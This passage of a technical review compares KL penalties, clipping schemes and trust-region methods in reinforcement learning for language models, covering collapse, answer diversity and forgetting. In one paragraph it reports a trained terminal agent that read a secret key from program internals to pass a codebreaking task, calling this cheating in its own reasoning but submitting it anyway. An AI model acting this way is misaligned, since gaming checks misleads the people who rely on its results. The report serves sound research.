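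The penalty is also not enough by itself in this theory. When β is small and many actions are rarely seen, the obvious method, which estimates the rewards and then solves for the best penalised policy, can fail badly on data from the reference policy. Liu's method avoids this by lowering the reward estimate for any action with few examples.

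## Online reinforcement learning with verified rewards and no penalty

Online training largely avoids driving the probability of stored bad answers ever lower, and when a program checks the answers, there is also no reward model to exploit. Many developers of reasoning models have therefore dropped the reference-policy penalty. Their runs can still collapse, but they now usually address this by limiting the policy's distance from the sampling policy μ rather than from the initial model.

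### How GRPO combines the reward and the penalty

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. With R for an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. With ρ for the token's importance ratio π/μ, GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

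min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β·k3

The first term raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones, until ρ leaves the band. The second term is the KL penalty in its k3 form.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty's relative strength depend on the prompt. It has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.24 when only one in 16 is. The penalty therefore restrains learning least on problems that the policy rarely or nearly always solves.

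When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so in a penalised run the only gradient comes from the penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. Such groups are common. The 9-billion-parameter terminal agent that Ivison and colleagues trained failed all 32 attempts at roughly 40% of its tasks. Ivison and colleagues discard these groups, as DAPO does, so adding a penalty to a recipe like theirs has a different effect from adding it to plain GRPO, which keeps them.

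### Reasons for leaving the penalty out

DAPO's developers argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting distribution anyway, so the reference-policy penalty designed for RLHF is unnecessary. Mistral's team made a similar observation about Magistral and added that running a reference model takes extra compute. Lambert puts more weight on the reward, because verified rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to make the model improve faster, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the reward's accuracy or on how far the model has to move.

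Lambert's argument depends on the accuracy of the check. In a small manual review, Ivison and colleagues found that their trained agent had solved a codebreaking task by reading the secret key from the program's internal data. The agent described this as cheating in its written reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. The check gave the solution zero, but a weaker one would have rewarded it, and most of the team's machine-written tasks had weak checks before repair. Even an accurate check can't stop a policy from settling on methods that work only on the training problems.

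The argument from distance is harder to assess, because a policy that moves far from the reference without a penalty may not have needed to move that far. Removing the penalty also does not lead to unlimited drift. Lambert shows a GRPO run that trained OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, directly from its base version with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward increased, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated. He describes this as a healthy run.

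### A collapse that the penalty barely resists

Some collapses with verified rewards would be hard to prevent even with a KL penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses models that lose reward for wrong answers but are allowed to decline to answer. Such a model can learn to decline every question, including those it could answer correctly.

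For a single prompt, let s be the probability that the policy attempts an answer, v the corresponding logit, v₀ the same logit in the reference and a the average reward for attempting, with declining worth zero. The gradient with respect to v is

s(1 − s) × [a − β(v − v₀)]

The factor in front multiplies both the reward and the penalty, and it approaches zero as s does. Suppose the reference attempts an answer 90% of the time and training has cut this to 0.1%. At β = 0.01, the penalty pulls the policy back towards answering with a strength of only about 0.00009. A policy that never answers has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which lowers the objective by only 0.023. The paper finds that, across realistic settings, preventing the collapse requires a β above the usual range of 0.001 to 0.05.

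Unlike reverse KL, forward KL becomes infinite if the policy never answers, so its pull in the same example is roughly a hundred times stronger, at about 0.009. The gradient of GRPO's k3 loss equals the forward KL gradient on average, but here nearly all of that pull would come from the one sample in a thousand that attempts an answer, and a typical batch would not include one.

### Current practice

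Published recipes differ in whether they keep the penalty, and in how much evidence accompanies the choice.

| Recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept, with a strength that varies by subject | Mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none |
| Magistral | None | Cost, and large drift even with the penalty |
| GLM-5 | None | Faster improvement |
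| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | Lambert reports the omission without a reason |
| TMax | β = 0 | A test in which a small penalty lowered the reward |

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 recipe also has no KL term. The institute's public training code still has a default β of 0.05, according to Lambert, so software defaults are a poor guide to what teams run.

"No penalty" in this table means no penalty for diverging from the starting model. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 as using online policy mirror descent, which regularises each round of training towards a recent policy. This is compatible with Lambert's account, because the recent policy is updated during training and so does not keep the model near its starting point.

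Lambert also reports that developers often dropped regularisation for reasoning models before those models used tools, but are bringing it back for tool-using agents, now to limit drift from the sampling policy. The training methods for GLM-5 and the Kimi models both discard the gradient from tokens whose probabilities under π and μ differ too much. GLM-5's method is called IcePop, and Kimi's sets a permitted interval for the log-ratio.

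### Two tests in agents that use tools

Most of the choices in the table have a stated reason but no published comparison to support them. For agents, however, two teams compared training with and without a penalty.

Ivison and colleagues report that the reference-policy penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward. They say this in one sentence, without giving a coefficient or scores, so it isn't clear whether the penalty lowered the best achievable reward or just slowed learning. Their final 9-billion-parameter model, trained without a penalty, scored 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 21.0% for its starting model.

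The team evaluated each run every 100 steps on an easier benchmark and kept the best checkpoint, which made instability less harmful. A run that collapsed at step 400 could still yield a good model from step 300. A developer who needs to keep training for much longer would have more reason to accept a lower reward in exchange for milder collapses.

The second test favoured a temporary penalty. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 models at JPMorganChase to answer questions by writing database queries. The model had up to eight turns to run queries, inspect the results and correct its mistakes. Using the small E4B version, the team compared β = 0 with a schedule that set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

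Without the penalty, the policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the scheduled penalty, entropy fell more slowly, to 0.20, and the model kept improving past step 100. The scheduled run raised accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%. The unpenalised run finished 2.09 points lower, which implies a final accuracy of only about 66.4%. The difference between the two runs is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions.

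This is better evidence than the TMax sentence because it gives the coefficients and the size of the effect. But it appears to compare only one run of each kind, and the 32-question gap could be partly due to chance. The schedule was also less effective at keeping entropy high in the 31-billion-parameter model, where entropy fell from 0.17 to between 0.02 and 0.08.

The two results are compatible, because a brief early penalty can preserve the variety that a policy needs for exploration, while a penalty kept on throughout training can limit its final reward. Neither team tested this explanation by comparing a constant penalty with a decaying one.

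### Loosening the penalty without removing it

A developer can also keep the penalty but update the reference. ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty doesn't come to dominate the updates. These resets can smooth training, but they don't limit the policy's total distance from the original model, as the earlier example of five rounds at β = 1 showed.

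Another option is to relax the penalty only where the reference model has low confidence. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) did this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, which, despite its title, keeps the penalty elsewhere. They used a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters that added numbers step by step. They first trained it on numbers of up to N digits, then used reinforcement learning on slightly longer ones, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum.

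Success depended on a few critical tokens, mainly where the model had to process a digit beyond the lengths it knew. A mistake on one of these tokens always led to a wrong sum, and the reference was much less certain about them than about the rest of the text. The new penalty weights each token by this certainty:

E[ Jᵇ log(π/π_ref) ], with J = (H_max − H)/H_max

Here H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is its largest possible value, and b is a hyperparameter. With b = 10, the penalty is 90% of its normal size for a token with J = 0.99 and 0.6% for a token with J = 0.6.

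For a model that had learned to handle numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained on eight, the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the ordinary one. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its initial level. This supports a narrower version of the argument from distance, since the policy had to move away from the reference, but only at a few tokens. Vassoyan and colleagues compared the two penalties with each other but not with training without a penalty, and they note that their model and task are far simpler than standard ones. The weighted penalty also does not help when the reference is confidently wrong.

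### Why a ratio is a poor measure of distance

PPO's clipping band restrains the policy from moving away from μ rather than from the reference model. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the example of a rare token and a common one to argue that the importance ratio is a poor measure of distance from μ when the vocabulary is large.

| | Rare token | Common token |
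|---|---|---|
| Probability under μ | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under π | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio π/μ | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL(μ‖π), counting all other tokens as one | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| PPO, band 0.8 to 1.2 | Blocks further increases | Allows further decreases |
| Limit of 0.15 on the change in probability | Allows further increases | Blocks further decreases |

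The change to the common token matters far more, because almost a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. Yet PPO stops the update for the rare token and allows it to continue for the common one.

The reason is visible in the formula for total variation, a measure of distance equal to half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

TV(μ, π) = ½ E_μ[ |ρ − 1| ]

The average weights each token's |ρ − 1| by the token's probability under μ, so a huge ratio on a rare token adds little. PPO tests |ρ − 1| for one sampled token without that weighting, so it relies on a single noisy sample of the distance it is supposed to limit.

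Clipping also slows exploration. If it limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% per batch, a useful token that starts at 0.0001 needs about 38 batches to reach 0.1. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which cuts this to about 28 batches.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by removing the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under μ, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning only a little. Removing just the lower limit made the model learn faster at first, but it then got worse as its entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. The lower limit mattered more for speed, which complicates DAPO's explanation for raising the upper one.

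### Limiting the change in probability

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, replaces the ratio test with an estimate D of the distance between μ and π at each token. It drops a token's gradient if either condition holds:

A > 0, ρ > 1 and D > δ

A < 0, ρ < 1 and D > δ

The method blocks an update only if the policy is already too far from μ at that token and the update would move it further away. The simplest version sets D to |π(y_t) − μ(y_t)|, the change in the sampled token's probability, which takes almost no compute. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens gave similar results.

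Using the change in probability gives each token its own clipping band, from 1 − δ/μ to 1 + δ/μ. At δ = 0.15, the band for the common token in the table is 0.85 to 1.15, while the upper limit for the rare token is about 1,500.

DPPO also has a theoretical guarantee, but it is too loose to explain the method's success. With rewards between −1 and 1 and answers of T tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that the error in predicting an update's benefit is at most 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest total variation at any token. For 10,000 tokens, this bound reaches 1 when D is just 0.00007. Practical thresholds are about 2,000 times larger, so the evidence for DPPO has to come from experiments.

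The most informative experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve them all. None of the compared methods penalised divergence from the starting model.

| Limit on the update | Result |
|---|---|
| None, with importance ratios | Collapse |
| None, with truncated importance ratios | Earlier collapse |
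| PPO-style clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapse |
| DPPO, measured from the sampler's probabilities | Stable, with nearly all problems solved |
| DPPO, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapse |

The recomputed probabilities in the table come from running the sampled text through the training software again before the update. Many open-source systems do this and then limit how far the policy can move from the recomputed values. The engine that generated the answers used slightly different probabilities, and the limit doesn't cover that difference. DPPO collapsed when the only change was to measure distance from the recomputed values, which is strong evidence that the mismatch between the engines matters. Using the sampler's probabilities also removes the extra pass, which Qi and colleagues say saves about 25% of the training compute.

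They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the unrestricted method. It was enough to block updates on below-average answers where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, training collapsed again. The harm thus came mainly from lowering the probability of tokens that had been likely under the sampler. This resembles the way offline training can keep lowering the probability of bad answers without limit, although here the answers are recent.

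In five larger tests on mathematics, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. Several tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a small part of the network. Small numerical differences can change the route, so developers often record the sampler's routes and replay them in training. DPPO did better without replay than the other methods did with it.

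Qi and colleagues also report faster gains with a learned reward. This shows that the method optimises the reward efficiently, but not that it stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, because an anchor that moves with the policy can't keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate.

### Correcting the policy instead of stopping it

DPPO removes a harmful gradient once a token crosses the threshold, but does nothing to bring the token back. Yao and colleagues replace the hard cut-off with a smooth weight. For updates that move away from μ, the weight is

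1 − |π(y_t) − μ(y_t)| / δ

At δ = 0.15, a shift of 0.075 halves the update, a shift of 0.15 stops it, and a shift of 0.30 reverses it at full strength. Updates that move towards μ get extra weight. In six settings, this method was at least as accurate as the best alternative. A version that applied the smooth weight only beyond DPPO's threshold did about as well, so the gain seems to come from pulling the policy back towards μ.

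The same experiments weaken the claim by Qi and colleagues that a trust region is essential. With no limit, performance declined in three of the six settings, including a drop from 25% to 17% for Qwen3-4B-Base. But in some settings the method performed strongly without a limit and clipping or masking made it worse, so a badly chosen limit can evidently do more harm than having none.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, correct a different weakness. DPPO decides whether an update moves away from μ by looking only at the sampled token. Suppose μ gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.18 and 0.32, while π gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The second token appears in a good answer. Its probability is already above its value under μ, so DPPO treats a further rise as a move away. But the rise would take probability mostly from the first token, which has overshot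 by much more. The full calculation, with k for the sampled token, is

(π_k − μ_k) + Σ π_i (μ_i − π_i) = 0.02 − 0.178 = −0.158

A negative result means raising the token's probability reduces KL(μ‖π), so the new mask allows the update. Zhou and colleagues report more stable and effective training across several model sizes and levels of numerical precision. But the prediction covers one token at a time, while a real update combines gradients from a whole batch.

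Much of this work comes from the same group of researchers, with Qi, Zhou and Yao co-writing both follow-up papers, so the TMax runs are useful as a separate test. Ivison and colleagues found that collapse seemed less severe with DPPO than with GRPO. Their version of GRPO also measured its ratios from the sampler's own probabilities, so the difference is more likely to come from how each method measures distance than from which probabilities it measures from.

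### What causes collapse in long agent runs

Answers in online training can differ from what the current policy would write because an older version of the policy generated them, or because the inference and training engines compute different probabilities for the same text. In the TMax runs, sampling and training ran at the same time, and answers could be up to four steps old. Reducing such delays fixes the staleness but not the mismatch between the engines.

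Long tasks magnify both. Suppose the two engines' log-probabilities differ by independent random errors of about 0.01 per token. The importance ratio for a whole answer is the product of its per-token ratios, so for an answer of 1,000 tokens it is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. For 65,536 tokens, the maximum in the TMax runs, the factor is about 13. Token-level methods avoid this noise because they never compute the product. But they also don't account for the possibility that the current policy might rarely produce the preceding text from which the sampler generated later tokens.

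Lambert concludes that the main failure in agent training is now drift from the sampler rather than from the starting model. He points to tasks with more than 20 turns, answers that span several versions of the policy, and the mismatch between engines. In the TMax work, instability increased after 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns.

Experiments that changed the mismatch directly are better evidence than the turn counts. Yao and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, for sampling only in one setting and for both sampling and training in another. GRPO and a related ratio-based method often collapsed before reaching reasonable accuracy. Ivison and colleagues instead raised the precision of Qwen 3.5's output layer, which greatly reduced the largest differences between the engines.

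Other TMax results suggest that numerical mismatch isn't the whole explanation. Qwen 3 8B showed no large differences between the engines during the first 100 steps, even without the higher-precision layer, but its training was unstable in similar ways. Staleness might explain this. The small number of answers per prompt in some runs might also explain it, since stability improved when the team increased the group size from 8 to 32. Longer tasks also put more load on the machines that execute the agent's commands, and slow commands can make a sound plan fail.

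A remedy's success doesn't identify the cause of collapse either. A small penalty towards the starting model made collapse less severe in TMax. The penalty may have helped by limiting drift from that model, but it also slows the policy's movement between batches, which keeps the policy closer to the sampler. Shah and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, at a β of only 0.005, to stabilise training on answers about ten steps old, which an earlier version of the policy had generated.

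There is good evidence that distance from the sampler causes some collapses, and it is plausibly the leading cause in long agent runs. But the evidence doesn't establish that it causes most of them. Establishing that would require agent runs that use each anchor alone and both together, over several random seeds, and record the policy's distance from the sampler and the reference model before the reward starts to fall.

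## Diversity of answers and forgetting of earlier skills

Developers often credit the reference-policy penalty with preserving both the variety of a model's answers and the skills it had before training. A model can lose either one without losing the other. For example, a model that learns to solve every equation by the same method has lost variety, but it may still translate as well as before. Researchers often measure variety with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. They measure forgetting by the drop in scores on unrelated tasks.

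### Many optimal policies for a right-or-wrong reward

When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a policy that repeats one correct answer scores the same at β = 0 as a policy that uses them all. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that even a tiny penalty breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the filtered reference, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL from the reference.

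Dymetman's example has five possible answers, and the first three are correct. The last two columns give the average reward minus β times the KL.

| Policy | Answers 1, 2 and 3 | Wrong answers | KL from reference | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filtered reference | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
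| Spread out, with some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Always answer 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The filtered reference comes first in both columns. But its lead over always giving answer 1 is only 0.016 at β = 0.01 and would be 0.0016 at β = 0.001. Noise in a training run could easily hide a difference that small.

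The network may also be unable to represent the filtered reference. A small penalty can then favour the less varied of the policies the network can represent. When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher than the spread-out one because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL. Dymetman argues that language models will often face this choice, since a model can repeat one correct answer by memorising a single sequence of tokens, but to reproduce the reference's odds over all correct answers it has to coordinate its choices at every point where those answers diverge.

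In a small simulation of this problem, the policy writes sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. The third token can depend only on the second, so the policy can't represent the filtered reference. At β = 0.2 the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to just one. Dymetman found policies of the same kind that stayed much closer to the filtered reference, but the one that best preserved coverage was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference. Preserving variety in this tiny model therefore meant losing most of the gain in accuracy, though a large language model can presumably combine the two better.

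Limits on what the policy could represent only partly explain the collapse. A more flexible policy that could match the filtered reference exactly also collapsed when trained with a small β from the start. Starting from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided this.

### Two correct answers with unequal odds

Even a policy that reaches the exact optimum may be less varied than a developer wants. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the odds between two answers under the best policy:

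log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If two answers have equal rewards, their reward difference is zero and their odds stay as they were in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. For example, if answers A and B are both correct and earn the same reward, but the reference policy gives A 15 times as often, the odds remain 15 to 1.

| | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
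| Reference | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.680 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 0.0001 |
| No penalty, training stopped at 99% correct | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1, with rescaled rewards | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00005 |

Lowering β removes the wrong answer but doesn't change the odds of B relative to A. Switching the direction of the penalty to forward KL doesn't change them either.

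GX-Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that some good answers end up with low probability. The term can mislead, because the best policy is no more lopsided between A and B than the reference was. The policy in the row without a penalty is more lopsided. That row comes from following the exact policy gradient in small steps, with a separate logit for each answer. Each correct answer's logit then rises in proportion to its current probability, so A's rises faster and the odds of A over B grow from 15 to about 200. A penalty opposes this, although a very weak one may act too slowly to matter.

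Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, find the same contrast in a model of how a policy chooses between reasoning strategies. Without a penalty, only the valid strategies with the highest initial probability survive, whereas with a vanishing penalty, the surviving strategies have the same relative odds as in the base model.

Unequal rewards can produce a much sharper collapse. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy gives every answer a probability above zero. The guarantee holds, but it is of little use to a developer who wants varied output, because a model will never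 in practice produce an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

### Rescaling the reward

The formula for the odds also shows how to make A and B equally likely: B's reward has to exceed A's by β log 15. GX-Chen and colleagues apply this to every good answer. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference finds most likely, and gives every other good answer the reward

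r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below a chosen quality threshold keep their original rewards. At β = 0.1, A's reward stays at 1 and B's becomes 1.27, which produces the last row of the table.

Subtracting the usual penalty, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), from this reward cancels π_ref(y) and leaves a constant minus β log π(y), so among good answers MARA amounts to an entropy bonus. On all other answers, the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference. A plain entropy bonus would also favour nonsense, but MARA applies its bonus only to answers above the threshold. That safeguard depends on an accurate reward. If a learned reward overrates a rare exploit, MARA will raise the exploit's reward further because it is rare.

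In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2, and either answer earned the full reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. The collapse under the ordinary penalty is more extreme than the formula for the best policy predicts, unless the base model almost never answered 2, so the training process probably contributed.

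The results were less clear in open-ended conversation. For Qwen3-1.7B, MARA raised a separate reward model's score from 1.28 to 1.45 with reverse KL and to 1.60 with forward KL. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the expected reward itself and says the KL penalty can offset it but needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. In the example, A's reward would become 3.3 and B's would become 50. A appears 15 times as often as B but receives a fifteenth of the reward, so both contribute equally to the average update. A penalty is then no longer necessary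 to keep both answers, though it can still be used to keep the policy near the reference. *SAGE* keeps the penalty but changes its target to encourage less common strategies where the model is uncertain.

### Narrower reasoning in recent runs

Cheng and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changes the variety of answers from larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model was more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

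They also used a language model to classify the strategy used in each solution to 240 questions. In equal-sized samples, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new. This compares trained and untrained models, so it doesn't show how much difference a penalty would have made.

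More varied answers don't necessarily make a better model. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for higher entropy during the first 500 training steps, then removed the bonus. Entropy rose while the bonus lasted, but final accuracy was no higher than in an ordinary run.

They had more success by splitting a fixed total reward among each problem's correct answers, so that a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. This raised scores on mathematics competitions by up to 10 to 12.5 points, often while entropy fell, so entropy alone doesn't show whether a penalty helps accuracy.

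### Correct reference answers as anchors

In the ARMOR experiments, Huang and colleagues resumed training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its best checkpoint with a KL penalty. None of the penalties they tried prevented the later decline while still allowing further progress. They got the same result with k2 as the penalty, so the biased gradient of k3 was not the cause.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of variety. They argue that reverse KL lets the policy keep only a few of the reference's solution patterns, and they cite the high forward KL in penalised runs as evidence.

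Forward KL also rises when a policy stops giving wrong answers, so a high value is weak evidence that the policy has lost good solutions. In the example with answers A and B, the policy trained without a penalty has a forward KL of about 2.5. The lost correct answer contributes only 0.03 of this, and nearly all the rest comes from the wrong answer the policy stopped giving. The filtered reference keeps every correct answer, yet its forward KL is infinite.

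ARMOR replaces the penalty with data. For each problem, it samples four answers from the frozen checkpoint and puts one correct answer in a training group of 16. The added answers are samples from the filtered reference, the same distribution that a vanishing penalty selects in theory. Training on the checkpoint's wrong answers would instead push the policy away from the checkpoint. The extra sampling adds about 25% to the compute needed to generate answers.

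The second part of the method treats the whole group as if it came from a mixture of the two models. It replaces the usual importance ratio with

[απ + (1 − α)π_ref] / [απ_old + (1 − α)π_ref]

where π_old is the sampling policy and α is 15/16 for this model. The change widens the clipping band for tokens that the reference considers likely. Suppose π_old gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.5. DAPO's ordinary upper limit would stop the increase at about 0.013, while ARMOR allows 0.022.

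The table compares the best DAPO checkpoint with the result of continuing from it with ARMOR, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: before, after | Qwen3-8B-Base: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 37.1, 43.0 | 37.0, 48.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.2, 18.1 | 28.1, 34.5 |
| AMC | 69.4, 76.1 | 71.7, 80.4 |
| Solved in at least one of 16 attempts, average of the three | 60.5, 62.3 | 70.6, 72.2 |
| GPQA, science questions | 38.3, 42.5 | 49.9, 56.3 |

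Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so the rows other than AIME 2024 are better evidence. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts also rose, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce coverage at that number of attempts.

The method's added answers prevented the decline but left a lower peak, while its mixed ratio alone raised the peak before performance fell again. The anchor also has to stay fixed for long enough. When it was reset at every step, Qwen3-8B-Base improved quickly at first but became unstable later.

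### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied the loss of earlier skills when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using supervised fine-tuning for some and GRPO without a KL penalty for others.

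Forgetting in the language models was measured as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. GRPO improved the new skill and left these scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial drops in these scores, most clearly after training on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A developer can therefore estimate forgetting without testing every earlier skill. In a toy problem, they trained a small image network to label digits as even or odd and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). For language models,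 R² was 0.71.

In the toy problem, reverse KL did nearly as well, at 0.93, while the best measure of change in the network's weights reached only 0.58. The usual penalty limits reverse KL, which is at least closely related to forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether distance from the starting model causes forgetting. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally accurate. They calculated the set closest to the starting model's own predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. In a second test, supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. Both tests suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, regardless of the training algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues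 don't explain why a larger KL on one task damages performance on another.

A further experiment, on the chemistry task, compared four methods to find out why reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point without a penalty. The methods differed in where the training answers came from and whether training pushed the model away from wrong ones.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
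|---|---|---|
| **Fresh answers from the policy** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| **Fixed answers from outside sources** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

Both methods in the top row kept more of the model's earlier skills and moved less in KL for the same accuracy. Training on wrong answers made little difference. On-policy training can only reweight answers the policy already gives, so each update tends to stay close to the current policy, whereas training on answers from another source can move it arbitrarily far.

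Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to its starting point. They model training as repeated filtering and refitting, which would preserve the 15-to-1 odds between A and B. Gradient steps on separate logits make those odds grow, as Cheng and colleagues' analysis also implies. However, a policy that gives only A is only slightly further from the reference, with a reverse KL of 1.20 compared with 1.14 for the filtered reference. A policy trained without a penalty can therefore lose nearly all its variety among correct answers while staying about as close to its starting point as any fully correct policy can.

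### Fresh answers compared with the penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty's contribution more directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks as well as mathematics and safety. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other skills improved slightly.

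| | Supervised: gain on task, loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

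Chen and colleagues then compared GRPO at β = 0.05 with GRPO at β = 0. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little, although they learned less. These results are good evidence that on-policy training usually doesn't need a penalty to avoid forgetting in runs of this size. They don't rule out a benefit in longer runs or on other tasks, such as the image reasoning in the APO experiments.

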